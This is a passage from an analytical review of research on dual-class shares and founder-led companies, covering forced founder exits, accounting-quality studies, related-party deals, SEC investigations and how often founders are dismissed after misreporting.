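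Kalanick stayed on Uber's board after he resigned. In August 2017 the venture capital firm Benchmark sued to remove him, alleging that he had concealed misdeeds when he won the right to fill three new seats. The parties settled as part of an investment led by SoftBank, a Japanese technology group. Kalanick sold almost a third of his 10% stake, and the board grew from 11 members to 17, which reduced his influence. He left the board in December 2019 after selling the rest of his shares.

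At WeWork, an office-rental company, the pressure on Adam Neumann was mainly financial. He held a majority of the votes through shares that at one point carried 20 votes each. In 2019 investors criticized the company's business model, culture and governance, and it abandoned its IPO while running short of cash. Neumann had also borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars from banks against his WeWork shares, so a fall in their value threatened him personally. He voted to remove himself as chief executive.

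SoftBank, WeWork's largest investor, then agreed to buy most of Neumann's shares, pay him consulting fees and lend him $500 million to repay the banks. Neumann's votes had not kept him in his job, but they helped him get these generous terms for leaving. The arrangement ended in a lawsuit and a settlement.

Loans against shares can put similar pressure on the founder of a listed company. When the share price falls, the lender can make a margin call, a demand for more collateral or repayment. John Foley, a founder of the exercise-bike company Peloton, had nearly 40% of its votes, and two co-founders had another 18%. Foley had pledged about a fifth of his stake as collateral, and Goldman Sachs asked him for more collateral as the share price collapsed. An activist hedge fund campaigned for his removal, and he stepped down as chief executive in February 2022. He denied that the margin calls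 were the main reason.

Legal trouble can also lead a founder with control to resign. Parker Conrad controlled three of the four board seats at Zenefits, a software company that also sold health insurance. He resigned in 2016 after admitting he had written software that let employees get around licensing rules for insurance brokers. The company's main investor had pushed for his departure, and he negotiated severance pay and kept his stock. At Pinterest, Ben Silbermann had 37% of the votes when he stepped down in 2022, after complaints of racism and sexism, an employee walkout and a 76% fall in the share price.

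Aran and Pollman chose these examples because the founders were forced out, so the examples show how removal can happen but not how often. Zuckerberg stayed at Meta through a major privacy scandal and a share price fall of more than 50%. Meta was still very profitable and did not need new money from investors. Elizabeth Holmes, whose shares in the blood-testing company Theranos carried 100 votes each, lost control only as the company was collapsing.

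The protection that super-voting shares give a founder seems to depend partly on the company's finances, as Aran and colleagues argue. Investors and lenders have the most influence when the company needs cash or its share price is falling. They have much less when misconduct is profitable, unless regulators, employees or the public penalize the company for it.

### Power that remains after resignation

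A founder who steps down as chief executive may keep most of the power that came with the job. Aran and colleagues traced 31 dual-class and 65 single-class chief executives who had left a continuing company, a few of them because of illness. The dual-class chief executives held an average of 36.1% of the votes when they left, compared with 6.1% for the others.

| After leaving the job | Dual-class (31) | Single-class (65) |
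|---|---|---|
| Became chair of the board | 52% | 38% |
| Kept another role at the company | 16% | 20% |
| Still an officer or director in July 2025 | 35% | 11% |
| Returned as chief executive | 13% | 6% |

Four people in each group returned, so the last row is weak evidence. The groups differ more in who was still an officer or director in 2025. Turnover studies count a departure whether the founder leaves entirely or becomes chair and helps choose a successor. A new chief executive may run the company day to day but depend on the founder's votes to keep the job.

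Founders can also regain power without extra votes. Aran and Pollman recount how Apple's board dismissed the chief executive, Gilbert Amelio, over poor results and a falling share price, and in 1997 brought back Steve Jobs, a co-founder who had earlier lost his position.

A board may also want a founder back because it believes investors, customers or employees will not accept anyone else, as when the AI developer OpenAI reinstated Sam Altman within days of dismissing him in November 2023. In both cases the founder could return only if directors agreed, whereas a founder with a majority of the votes could have elected directors who would.

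### Majority controllers and removal for misconduct

Most chief executives in these studies could not have blocked their removal alone. Only 11 of the 79 in Aran and colleagues' dual-class group had a majority of the votes at the IPO, and the median share of the votes was 18.4%. Venture capital investors together held 37% on average. Chief executives also left more often where those investors had more votes, but there was no sign that such companies responded more strongly to poor results.

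Aran and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a chief executive's share of the votes and the chance of departure. But the sample had little chance of revealing an effect specific to majority control. The study followed the dual-class companies for an average of 5.4 years each, until their chief executive left or the study ended. If the 11 majority controllers were typical, there would have been about four ordinary departures among them at the dual-class group's rate of 7.0% a year. If control halved that rate, there would have been about two, a difference that chance alone could easily explain.

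The data also don't show which departures involved misconduct. Aran and colleagues sorted ordinary departures into those where news reports or press releases mentioned poor performance and those described as retirement or a new opportunity. Of the 30 at dual-class companies, 20 were in the second group. A founder who left after an internal investigation could be in either group, because companies often hide the reason for a resignation. Dismissals after a company corrects false accounts would be a closer test.

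Turnover figures also don't record failed attempts at removal. If directors want to dismiss a majority controller for misconduct but expect to lose their own seats, the controller appears in the data as a chief executive still in post, just as a founder whom nobody wants to replace does. The similar replacement rates are therefore good evidence about chief executives at dual-class companies as a group, most of whom others could outvote, but weak evidence about a majority controller who has broken the law and refuses to leave.

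## Accounting quality and internal controls at controlled companies

Directors, lenders and regulators cannot act against a controller who takes money from a company until they know about it, and much of what they know comes from the company's accounts. The controller's own managers prepare those accounts. There are equally good theoretical reasons to expect super-voting shares to make the accounts more reliable or less reliable.

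### Less pressure to inflate profits, more room to hide self-dealing

Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $100 million, but it is on course to earn $98 million. A chief executive whom shareholders can dismiss may make up the $2 million by cutting research or by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. A founder with a majority of the votes can report $98 million and keep the job. Palas and Solomon, in *The Quality of Earnings Information in Dual-Class Firms*, describe this as freedom from market pressure. When Google listed with dual-class shares in 2004, its founders promised not to smooth their quarterly results, a promise they borrowed from Warren Buffett, the chairman of Berkshire Hathaway.

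Suppose the same founder has the company overpay by $10 million for supplies from a business the founder owns. The founder then has a reason to keep the accounts vague, and directors who owe their seats to the founder may not insist on detail. Under the agency argument, accounts should therefore be less credible where insiders have many votes and little equity.

Both effects can occur at the same company. A founder may report a bad quarter honestly but disclose as little as possible about a deal with a relative's firm. Tests for inflated profits would probably miss that deal, since overpaying the relative's firm lowers reported profit and the accounts may contain no false numbers.

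Founders who will need more money also have a reason to keep investors' trust. Palas and Solomon give the example of Roku, a streaming company that listed with dual-class shares in 2017 and announced another share sale two years later. This incentive is weaker at a company that can pay for its plans out of profits.

Directors' own shareholdings may matter too. Palas and Solomon describe an experiment by Rose and colleagues (2013) in which 72 serving company directors considered a dispute between management, which wanted aggressive accounting, and the head of internal audit, who proposed a more moderate treatment. Directors who owned stock gave management less support because they thought investors would see the inflated profit as self-serving. The experiment examined equity rather than voting power, but the result fits the argument that controllers with small equity stakes are the main concern.

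### Four measures and their distance from fraud

A company's profit differs from the cash it collects, because accountants record sales and costs when they arise and not when money changes hands. The gap between the two is called accruals:

profit = cash flow from operations + accruals

Some accruals follow from the nature of the business. A fast-growing company, for instance, has many unpaid invoices. Researchers estimate a normal level from similar companies and call the rest discretionary, or abnormal, accruals. A company with $1 billion of assets, a profit of $80 million and operating cash flow of $50 million has accruals of $30 million. If the estimated normal level is $10 million, the other $20 million, or 2% of assets, is discretionary. The managers may have made optimistic guesses, or the company may be unusual. Even deliberate optimism is often legal, because accounting rules leave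 room for judgement, so discretionary accruals fall well short of proving fraud.

A restatement corrects accounts that a company has already published. It is firmer evidence because someone has found an actual error, but the error may be honest, and undiscovered fraud leads to no restatement.

Internal controls are checks meant to catch mistakes and theft, such as requiring two people to approve a payment. A material weakness is a flaw in these controls serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could get through. US companies disclose material weaknesses under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A company can have a material weakness without any error or theft having occurred. Counting disclosed weaknesses also makes a company that finds and admits a flaw look worse than one that conceals the same flaw.

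Related-party transactions, which are deals between a company and insiders such as directors, officers or a controlling shareholder, come closest to self-dealing. Min, in *The SEC and the Courts' Cooperative Policing of Related Party Transactions*, notes that they can benefit the company as well as harm it. For example, a founder might rent the company an office at a fair price. A deal becomes misconduct if its terms are unfair and the insider has breached a duty, or if someone illegally conceals it. Counts of these deals also depend on what companies choose to report. Min collected the disclosures of the 50 largest companies on the Fortune list and came to doubt that the current rules work well, partly because the federal requirements are ambiguous.

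### Control weaknesses and insider deals in the S&P 1500

In two reviews, Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, counted weaknesses in internal controls and related-party deals at controlled companies in the S&P 1500. Quinn describes the first review, from 2012, in *Controlled Companies in the S&P 1500*. The firm identified 114 controlled companies, of which 79 had several classes of stock with unequal votes. The other 35 had a single class and a person or group that owned at least 30% of it. Only six of those 35 had an owner with more than half the shares, so most would not have met the stock exchanges' definition of a controlled company.

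Not all of the 79 companies had ten-vote shares. At 45 of the 79, at least one class of stock had the right to elect a fixed number or proportion of the directors. The comparison group included some companies with unequal votes but no controller. The review therefore compares controlled companies with the rest, not dual-class companies with single-class ones.

| 2012 review | Controlled companies | Other companies |
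|---|---|---|
| Material weakness in the latest two years | 3.7% (4 companies) | 1.9% (26 companies) |
| Related-party transactions | 14.8% | 7.2% |
| Average value of those transactions | $10.1 million | $10.2 million |

Both rates were about twice as high at controlled companies, but only four controlled companies had a material weakness. The percentages imply that the review had data on about 108 controlled companies. At the other companies' rate, two of the 108 would have had a material weakness, and four or more would have had one by chance about 15% of the time.

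The difference in related-party deals is much harder to attribute to chance. The rate implies that about 16 controlled companies had such deals, compared with the eight expected at the other companies' rate. Most of the excess came from controlled companies with several share classes. Quinn reports that controlled companies with one class had these deals at less than half the rate of those with several, and only slightly more often than companies without a controller.

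These are all simple counts, not adjusted for size or industry, and controlled companies differed from the others in both. More than half of the media companies in the index were controlled (16 of 30), but none of the banks or utilities were. The median controlled company was worth $1.51 billion, compared with $2.12 billion for the others. Smaller companies may have fewer accounting staff and so weaker controls, whoever owns them. Family companies may also be more likely to employ relatives or lease property from them, with or without a second class of shares.

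The 2016 follow-up, *Controlled Companies in the Standard & Poor's 1500* (Kamonjoh, 2016), found no material weaknesses at any controlled company. The number of controlled companies had fallen by about 8% since 2012, to roughly 105. A count of zero would happen only about 2% of the time if their true rate were still 3.7%, as in 2012, and about 13% of the time if it were 1.9%, the 2012 rate at other companies. Together, the two reviews found four weaknesses in some 213 observations, which is also 1.9%. This combined rate is only a rough guide because many companies appear in both reviews, but it suggests that the 2012 difference in control weaknesses was due to chance in a small sample.

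Related-party deals had become less common at controlled companies by 2016 but were still more frequent than at other companies, according to a study by Kamonjoh funded by the nonprofit institute IRRCi (2016). Their average value rose from about $10 million to $245.7 million, five times the average at other companies. Kamonjoh attributes the increase mainly to very large deals at two companies, Century Aluminum and the tobacco company Reynolds American. Without them, the average was $4.2 million.

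The 2012 review listed both companies as controlled through a single class of stock. British American Tobacco owned 41.8% of Reynolds American. Unequal voting rights therefore had nothing to do with the most striking number in the follow-up, which reflected business between companies and their large shareholders.

In the same review, controlled companies with several share classes paid their chief executives 40% more on average than non-controlled companies did, but their median pay was $1.16 million lower. Kamonjoh attributes the higher average largely to media companies.

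In 2012, 66.3% of directors at controlled companies were independent, compared with 80.5% at other companies. But the audit committees, which oversee the accounts, were almost equally independent, at 98.2% in controlled companies and 99.4% elsewhere. That may help explain why control weaknesses were about as rare at controlled companies as at others. In 2016, however, controlled companies were less likely, by more than nine percentage points, to have boards where at least 30% of directors had financial expertise.

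### Tests for manipulated profits

Academic studies are better evidence than the S&P 1500 counts because they adjust for size, industry and other differences, but their findings conflict. Palas and Solomon review five earlier studies: Francis and colleagues (2005), Jiraporn (2005), Chen (2008), Nguyen and Xu (2010) and Lobanova and colleagues (2019). The table compares the findings of those five studies with Palas and Solomon's own.

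| Study | Years of data | Measure | Accounts at dual-class companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francis and colleagues | 1990–1999 | Link between profits and share returns | Less informative |
| Jiraporn | 1993, 1995, 1998 | Abnormal accruals | More manipulation |
| Chen | 1994–2006 | Accruals, profit targets, research cuts | Less manipulation |
| Nguyen and Xu | 1995–2006 | Abnormal accruals, analysts' forecasts | Less manipulation |
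| Lobanova and colleagues | 1993–2012 | Link between profits and share returns | Less informative |
| | | Accruals | Better quality |
| Palas and Solomon | 2012–2017 | Persistence and prediction of profits | Better quality |

Nguyen and Xu found that dual-class companies had smaller abnormal accruals and were less likely to meet or just beat analysts' profit forecasts. A cluster of companies a cent above the forecast suggests that some managers adjusted the accounts to get there. The lower rate at dual-class companies therefore suggests less manipulation, as the market-pressure argument predicts.

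Chen looked for the same kind of bunching in the profits of 190 dual-class companies and matched single-class ones. Only the single-class companies showed a break at the point where profits just met the target. The dual-class companies also had fewer extreme accruals, and they seemed less willing to reach a short-term target by releasing reserves set aside in good times. Chen treated cuts in research spending as another way to reach a target, because they raise this year's profit at the expense of later profits.

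Jiraporn had found the opposite in 145 dual-class companies, with abnormal accruals 2.6% higher on average.

Palas and Solomon approached the question differently. They collected the electronic filings of 245 dual-class companies and 2,809 single-class companies in the same industries, and asked how well past profits predicted later ones. The idea is that a temporary boost from accounting tricks soon reverses, so honest profits should last longer. Their main regression is

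EPS = a + b × (average EPS over the previous four quarters) + c × S + d × S × (average EPS over the previous four quarters)

where EPS is profit per share and S is 1 for a single-class company and 0 for a dual-class one. The persistence of profits is b at dual-class companies and b + d at single-class companies, so a negative d means that dual-class profits last longer.

After matching similar companies and adjusting for profitability, debt, growth and other traits, Palas and Solomon estimated that when average profit over the past year was $1 a share higher, this quarter's profit was about 60 cents higher at dual-class companies and 50 cents higher at single-class ones. The gap was similar for profit a year ahead, but two years ahead it was no longer statistically significant in the matched sample.

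Profits at dual-class companies were also a better guide to the next quarter's cash flow, which is harder for managers to manipulate than profit. In the matched sample, this result was significant only at the 10% level, and it was not significant at longer horizons. Palas and Solomon also used 58 financial ratios to predict whether profit per share would rise or fall. Their models were right 74.4% of the time for dual-class companies and 66.5% for single-class companies.

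Profits can persist without being honestly reported. A publisher with long subscriptions has steadier profits than a start-up, however careful the accounting at each. Managers can also make profits look more persistent by smoothing them, as Palas and Solomon acknowledge. Their handling of the data adds to the doubt. On average, more than a third of the figures they needed were missing, and they filled the gaps with statistical estimates. They also replaced the highest and lowest 2.5% of values with estimates, although serious manipulation might show up in those extremes.

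One of Palas and Solomon's results is hard to interpret as a difference in honesty. When they ran the regression quarter by quarter, past profits explained 91% of the variation in profits at dual-class companies and about 20% at single-class ones. Before any adjustments, the two groups had almost the same slope. Such a large gap in fit may reflect a few unusual companies or some other feature of the data.

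### Similar numbers of companies correcting their accounts

Palas and Solomon also searched filings from 2012 to 2017 for restatements, which are more closely related to misconduct than persistence is. The two groups differed much less in restatements than in persistence.

| | Dual-class | All single-class | Matched single-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations with a restatement | 16.3% | 16.2% | 17.4% |
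| Restatement filings per observation | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Filings per observation with a restatement | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In Palas and Solomon's data, which appear to consist of company-years, dual-class companies were about as likely as others to restate their accounts in a given year. The difference in the matched sample was not statistically significant in a simple comparison and reached only the 10% level in a regression. The clear difference was in the number of filings. Among companies that restated, single-class companies filed about two restatements each and dual-class companies about one and a half. Palas and Solomon's conclusion that fewer dual-class companies restate is stronger than these results support.

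The number of filings is a poor measure of how serious the errors were, because one filing may correct a large fraud while three deal with minor mistakes. Share structure also explained less than 1% of the variation in restatements in all of the regressions, so knowing that a company has dual-class shares barely helps predict whether it will restate.

Larcker and colleagues (2007) reached a similar result when they treated unequal votes as one of 15 takeover defenses. Companies with more of these defenses had slightly more restatements, but the link was not statistically significant. Only 9% of the companies they studied had dual-class shares, so the study is a weak test of unequal votes alone.

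### Why the studies disagree

The findings conflict mostly because the studies used different measures. The two studies that measured the link between profits and share returns found dual-class accounts less informative, while those that tested for manipulation mostly found less of it at dual-class companies. Lobanova and colleagues used both measures on the same companies and got both results, so the sample or period cannot explain the difference in their study.

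Profits can be real even if they are only weakly linked to share returns. Investors may discount real profits because they expect insiders to waste some of the money, which would fit Masulis and colleagues' result for cash. They may also know less about these companies. Palas and Solomon cite evidence from Lobanova and colleagues for the US, and from Li and Zaiats (2017) for companies around the world, that dual-class companies have a poorer information environment. Their measures included disagreement among analysts' forecasts, forecast errors and the cost of trading the shares.

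Jiraporn's result is the exception, since it comes from abnormal accruals, the same measure Nguyen and Xu used to reach the opposite conclusion. The sample and period may matter. Jiraporn used three separate years in the 1990s, while Nguyen and Xu used a larger set of companies over 12 years. Their data also run past 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules on accounts and internal controls, but none of these studies tested whether the law changed the comparison. Lobanova and colleagues' results over a longer period also favored dual-class companies, so on balance the US evidence on accruals favors them.

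Results from other countries may differ. Fan and Wong (2002) studied 977 companies in seven East Asian economies between 1991 and 1995 and found that reported profits were less informative to investors where the gap between votes and cash-flow rights was wider. Those gaps came from chains of companies that owned each other's shares, not from dual-class stock. The study also used share returns, so it has the same problem of interpretation as the US work. The OECD warns that unequal votes may make it easier for insiders to move assets out of a company, particularly where minority shareholders have less legal protection. Good accounting at US dual-class companies may therefore be partly due to US courts and regulators.

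Most of the US tests also don't measure the width of the wedge, which is what the agency argument is about. Palas and Solomon, for example, recorded only whether a company had more than one class of shares. The average for dual-class companies could look good even if a few with very wide wedges had unreliable accounts.

### Announcing bad news

Many companies also voluntarily issue earnings guidance, a forecast of their own profits for the coming quarter, before their accounts appear. In *Dual‐Class Firms and Voluntary Disclosure of Earnings Guidance*, Dayani found that dual-class companies issue more guidance than others, especially when the news is bad. Their forecasts were as accurate and precise as those of other companies. These companies were also less likely to release the news at a convenient moment, such as after the market had closed.

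Dayani attributes this to the insiders' security. The market and the board may punish an executive who announces a poor quarter early, and a controller has less to fear from either. Consistent with this explanation, the effect was stronger at companies that founders controlled or managed, and it grew as companies aged. Dayani also ran a difference-in-differences test on companies that unified their share classes, although companies choose when to do so.

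The growth with age fits poorly with the view that long-serving controllers become steadily worse for outside shareholders. Kim and colleagues interpreted a rising premium on super-voting shares as a sign that private benefits grow as companies age. Both could be true if older founders become more open about business results while taking more for themselves.

Dual-class managers also issued guidance more often when the risk of litigation was higher, which Dayani links to how much of their money and reputation is tied up in the company. In those cases, managers may have been candid because they feared lawsuits rather than because they were free from shareholder pressure.

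However, Wang and Yang cite earlier work by Tinaikar (2009) that associates dual-class shares with less voluntary disclosure in general. Profit forecasts are only one kind of voluntary disclosure, and they reveal little about deals with insiders.

### The missing comparison with proven misconduct

These studies examine conditions in which accounting fraud might happen, or signs that may accompany it. None compares dual-class and single-class companies by proven fraud, enforcement action or regulatory penalties. The results do not support the claim that dual-class companies in general falsify their accounts more than others, but they also cannot show that controllers commit fewer frauds. They provide almost no evidence about offenses outside the accounts, such as bribery or cheating customers.

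A direct test of whether dual-class shares raise the risk of accounting fraud would need far more companies than most of this research has. Palas and Solomon's sample of 245 dual-class companies over six years gives about 1,470 company-years. If regulators penalized accounting fraud in one company-year out of 500, a sample of that size would contain about three cases. If dual-class shares doubled the risk, there would be about six, but six or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time even if the shares made no difference. The test would also have to account for undetected fraud.

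The S&P 1500 review has some evidence about what happens after a scandal becomes public. After a phone-hacking scandal at News Corp, four directors received less than 70% of the votes. Without the stake that Rupert Murdoch controlled, they would have received less than 40%. At Walmart, investors campaigned against directors over their response to an alleged bribery scandal, and support for one director fell to 84.3% overall but 61.9% among shareholders outside the controlling group. Two cases are not enough to show that control encourages misconduct, but in both, the outside shareholders who objected were outvoted even though the allegations were already public.

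## Law-breaking and its punishment at founder-led companies

Direct evidence on law enforcement is easier to find for founder-led companies than for dual-class ones, but most founder-led listed companies have a single class of shares. Findings about founders are therefore mostly about people with no extra votes. These findings can show whether founders break the law more often and whether they are punished for it, but they offer little evidence on how super-voting shares affect either.

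### Secret investigations

SEC staff usually start with a tip, a complaint or a referral. They inquire informally, then open a formal investigation if the matter looks serious. If they find enough evidence, they recommend charges, and the commissioners almost always agree. Opening an investigation does not mean the SEC has found wrongdoing, and the company does not have to tell its shareholders. *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (2020), by Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues, covers 12,861 formal investigations that closed between 2000 and 2017. It found that about 10% of listed companies were targets in an average year, and that companies initially disclosed only 19% of the investigations.

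Bai, Khurana and Wang (2023), in *Patrolling the Securities Laws*, used similar records to compare founder-led companies with others. They obtained the records under the Freedom of Information Act and matched them to companies in the S&P 1500. Their sample has 26,751 company-years from 2,882 companies between 1997 and 2016. A company counts as founder-led in any year when its chief executive is one of its founders, however many shares or votes that person has. Founder-led companies make up 31% of the company-years.

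The SEC investigated 4.4% of the company-years. After adjusting for size, age, industry, share-price volatility, past restatements and other traits, Bai and colleagues found that the rate was 0.8 percentage points higher at founder-led companies, a difference equal to 18% of the average rate. When they compared founder-led companies only with closely matched ones, the gap was 1.0 or 1.3 points, depending on the matching method. The gap remained after they also adjusted for dual-class status, so unequal votes do not seem to explain it.

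### Does having a founder in charge cause the investigations?

Founders may lead the kinds of company that would be investigated more often no matter who ran them. Bai and colleagues tried to rule this out with instrumental variables, the method that Gompers and colleagues applied to share structure. One instrument was whether the chief executive had founded another company before. The other was the number of people who founded the present company, since a company with several founders is more likely to be led by one of them. With either instrument, founder leadership was associated with significantly more investigations.

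Neither instrument is convincing. Someone who has founded several companies may be bolder or better known than other executives, and Bai and colleagues argue that such traits attract the SEC's attention. The recorded number of founders averages 0.19, although every company has at least one, so the data must show zero for most companies. The estimates are also implausibly large. They imply that having a founder in charge would raise a 4.4% chance of investigation to about 44% with the first instrument and 19% with the second.

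Bai and colleagues also ran a difference-in-differences test on founders who left because of death or illness. They compared these companies with other founder-led companies over the three years before the departure and the three years that began with it. The yearly chance of an investigation fell by about 15 percentage points relative to the comparison group. (The paper's introduction puts the fall at 18 points.)

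A fall of 15 points is far too large to be the ordinary effect of having a founder in charge, which the main regression estimates at 0.8 points. Before the departures, the rate of SEC investigations at these companies was already 11 to 12 points higher than at other founder-led companies, so most of the fall was a return to the usual rate. Some of the illnesses may also have been connected with the investigations, because a founder under scrutiny has a reason to resign on health grounds. The test therefore adds little evidence beyond the original correlation.

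### Hidden wrongdoing or suspicion of founders

Founder-led companies might attract more investigations because they break the law more often. The SEC might also be quicker to suspect a powerful and famous founder than a hired manager who behaves in the same way. Bai and colleagues favor the second explanation, mainly because they found no sign of worse accounting:

| Outcome | Founder-led companies compared with others | Average for all companies |
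|---|---|---|
| Formal SEC investigation | +0.8 points | 4.4% |
| Size of discretionary accruals | −0.3% of assets | 6% of assets |
| Restatement that reduced profits | +0.3 points (not significant) | 9% |
| SEC enforcement release on accounting | +0.5 points (not significant) | 1.4% |
| SEC comment letter on the annual report | about +2 points | 27% |

Of these measures, the enforcement releases, in which the SEC announces action over accounting or auditing misconduct, are the closest to proven law-breaking. But the test was too weak to support much of a conclusion. If founder-led companies had 18% more enforcement releases, to match their extra investigations, the difference would be about 0.25 points, smaller than the estimate's standard error of 0.4. The 95% range runs from roughly −0.3 to +1.3 points, so founder-led companies could have slightly fewer enforcement releases than others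 or nearly twice as many.

Shareholders sued founder-led companies less often, although the size of the difference is unclear. Bai and colleagues report that the rate of shareholder lawsuits was 11 percentage points lower at these companies, a difference equal to 85% of the 13% average. Read the same way, their results imply that an ordinary rise in share-price volatility (one standard deviation) would add 35 points to the chance of a lawsuit, which is hard to believe. The published figures look like raw regression coefficients, which do not translate directly into percentage points. If they are, the difference is nearer two points, or about a sixth of the average. The result is significant only at the 10% level. *Three Essays on Risks of Firms Led by Founder-CEOs* (Nishikawa, 2020) also found a lower risk of litigation at founder-led companies in a sample of US public firms.

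Fewer lawsuits might mean better conduct, or just that shareholders had less to complain about because the shares had done well. Lawyers often look for a case after a large fall in the share price. Bai and colleagues found higher profitability and lower volatility at founder-led companies, but Nishikawa, who also studied the S&P 1500, found that these companies were riskier overall, with more risk in their operations and less in their finances.

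Bai and colleagues then examined which founders the SEC was more likely to investigate. They used a chief executive's share of the top five executives' pay as a sign of power, and profitable but unexercised stock options as a sign of overconfidence. Founders who scored higher on either measure were investigated more often. Moving from the lowest quarter to the highest on the overconfidence measure raised the chance of an investigation by 1.2 percentage points. Investigations were also more common among founders whose companies had more patents, which Bai and colleagues treat as a sign of risk-taking, and among founders whose names people searched for more often on Google. Once the regressions controlled for power, overconfidence or patents, the remaining effect of being a founder was no longer statistically significant.

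These results fit both explanations. A regulator might distrust a powerful, overconfident chief executive, but such an executive might also be more likely to break the law. Bai and colleagues cite earlier research that found more securities class actions at companies with overconfident executives. Fame is better evidence for their view, because a well-known founder attracts more tips even when behaving no differently from anyone else. The comment letters also give their view some support. They come from a separate SEC division, which reviews every company's filings at least once every three years and also had more questions for founder-led companies.

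A company with clean accounts may still have broken the law in other ways. The SEC also investigates insider trading and misleading public statements, which can leave accruals and restatements unchanged. Its investigations generally seem to involve real trouble, since Blackburne and colleagues found that they predict large declines in a company's later performance. However, this result covers all companies, not just founder-led ones, and the cost of an investigation could itself explain some of the decline.

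The proportion of investigations that end in charges would help to show whether the extra investigations at founder-led companies reflect more wrongdoing or only more suspicion. Suppose the SEC opens 42 investigations per 1,000 company-years at other companies and 50 at founder-led ones, and a fifth of the 42 lead to charges. If the extra eight reflect the usual kind of wrongdoing, a fifth of the 50 should also lead to charges. If they reflect only suspicion, the proportion should fall to about 17%. The figures for enforcement releases cannot replace this test, because they cover only accounting and auditing cases and count them across all companies, investigated or not.

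### Who loses the job after false accounts

The evidence on punishment is clearer. Leone and Liu (2010), in *Accounting Irregularities and Executive Turnover in Founder-Managed Firms*, studied 96 newly public companies with accounting irregularities. The companies announced restatements between 1997 and 2006, according to the magazine CFO, and several well-known ones faced accusations of fraud. Founders were much less likely than other chief executives to lose their jobs, while their finance chiefs were more likely to:

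| After the restatement | Founder as chief executive | Other chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive lost the job | 29% | 49% |
| Finance chief left, where the chief executive stayed | about 60% | about 30% |

Across all the companies, about 65% of finance chiefs lost their jobs, but more than 80% did where a founder was in charge.

Leone and Liu tested whether founders know less about accounting than other chief executives and so leave more of the responsibility to the finance chief. Business degrees and accounting experience, their measures of knowledge, explained none of the difference. They suggest instead that boards value founders more and that internal investigations may be subtly biased toward blaming someone else. In support of this, finance chiefs dismissed from founder-led companies were later less likely to face SEC enforcement than those dismissed elsewhere, and more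 likely to find another job.

In 2006, the finance chief of GMH Community Trust wrote to the board about pressure from his boss to use aggressive accounting. The audit committee concluded there had been no wrongdoing, but the company decided to restate its profits and dismissed the finance chief on the same day.

Leone and Liu's study included only 96 companies with irregularities, but dismissal rates were almost the same in a larger study, *Explaining CEO Retention in Misreporting Firms* (2016). It covered 427 cases of intentional misreporting between 1993 and 2007, and the chief executive kept the job in 244 of them (57%). Its figures imply that about 30% of founders and 50% of other chief executives were dismissed. After adjusting for the severity of the misreporting, past performance and the make-up of the board, Beneish, Marshall and Yang estimated that founders were 21.4% less likely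 to be dismissed.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as a dismissal. Beneish and colleagues treated founders who were also chair as having stayed if they resigned as chief executive but remained on the board, because they regard such resignations as window dressing. Their totals imply 14 such cases. Counting these as departures would raise the share of founders who left to about 40% and halve the gap with other chief executives to about 10 percentage points.

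Directors may have good reasons to keep a founder, who may know the business better than any successor could. Losing both the chief executive and investors' trust at once could also do shareholders further harm. Beneish and colleagues accept that the result fits this explanation as well as it fits the view that founders have too much power over the board. They also found that chief executives in general were 15.1% more likely to keep their jobs if they and the outside directors had both sold unusual amounts of stock while the accounts were false. This suggests that directors' own interests can affect the decision.

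Protection from dismissal seems to weaken when the SEC acts. The SEC had taken enforcement action against half of the companies that dismissed their chief executive, compared with 19% of those that did not. Beneish and colleagues also cite Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), who found that 88% of chief executives named in SEC cases left, though over a longer period. A board that will not dismiss a founder over false accounts may do so once a regulator has accused the founder personally.

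A founder who keeps the job can still lose money when the company is investigated. Bai and colleagues cite a study by Solomon and Soltes (2021) of investigations that ended without sanctions. In the year after the investigation began, shares of companies that disclosed it did 12.7% worse than shares of companies that did not. For a founder with 15% of a $10 billion company, that shortfall would be about $190 million. A founder who had sold most of their equity but kept voting control would lose much less.

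Neither dismissal study isolates the effect of extra votes. Beneish and colleagues adjusted for the board's share of the stock but not its share of the votes. Since most founder-led companies have one class of shares, the results suggest that founders often keep their jobs after accounting scandals without super-voting shares. A founder with a majority of the votes should be even harder to dismiss, but no comparable figure exists for such founders.

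### Offenses that nobody detects

All figures for law-breaking depend on how much of it comes to light. If a fraction T of companies break the law and investigators catch a fraction d of those, the observed rate is

R = T × d

Suppose 10% of companies in each of two groups break the law. If investigators catch 30% of the offenders in one group and 50% in the other, the observed rates are 3% and 5%. The second group looks much worse although its conduct is the same. To compare the true rates of groups A and B, one has to correct for the difference in detection:

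T_A / T_B = (R_A / R_B) × (d_B / d_A)

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen to estimate the share of corporate frauds that ordinary scrutiny catches. After the Enron scandal in late 2001, journalists, investors and new auditors examined Andersen's former clients, about a fifth of large US listed companies, much more closely than usual. Dyck and colleagues assumed that fraud had been equally common at these companies and at others before the scandal, and found support for this in earlier research. If frauds then come to light at 6% of the former clients and 2% of other companies, for example, ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of frauds, and less if some at the former clients stayed hidden.

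Their estimates vary with the measure of misconduct:

| Measure | Highest likely detection rate | Smallest correction to the observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors exposed | 29% | × 3.4 |
| Accounting restatements | 34% | × 2.9 |
| Securities fraud in class actions | 47% | × 2.1 |
| SEC enforcement releases on accounting | 52% | × 1.9 |

Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is 33%, with a 95% range of 24% to 45%. They use "fraud" loosely, because companies usually settle such cases before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive.

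These estimates are for large companies in general, so using them to adjust the figures for founder-led and other companies would multiply both by the same number and leave the comparison unchanged. But they help show how misleading the comparison could be if detection rates differ. Suppose both groups have enforcement releases in 1.4% of company-years. If the SEC catches 52% of offenders at other companies but only 26% at founder-led ones, the true rates are 2.7% at other companies and 5.4% at founder-led ones.

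The detection rate at founder-led companies could also be higher than elsewhere. If the SEC investigates founders more often merely because they are famous, it should catch a larger share of their offenses. Equal numbers of enforcement releases would then suggest that founders break the law less often. The wide range around Bai and colleagues' estimate is consistent with either possibility.

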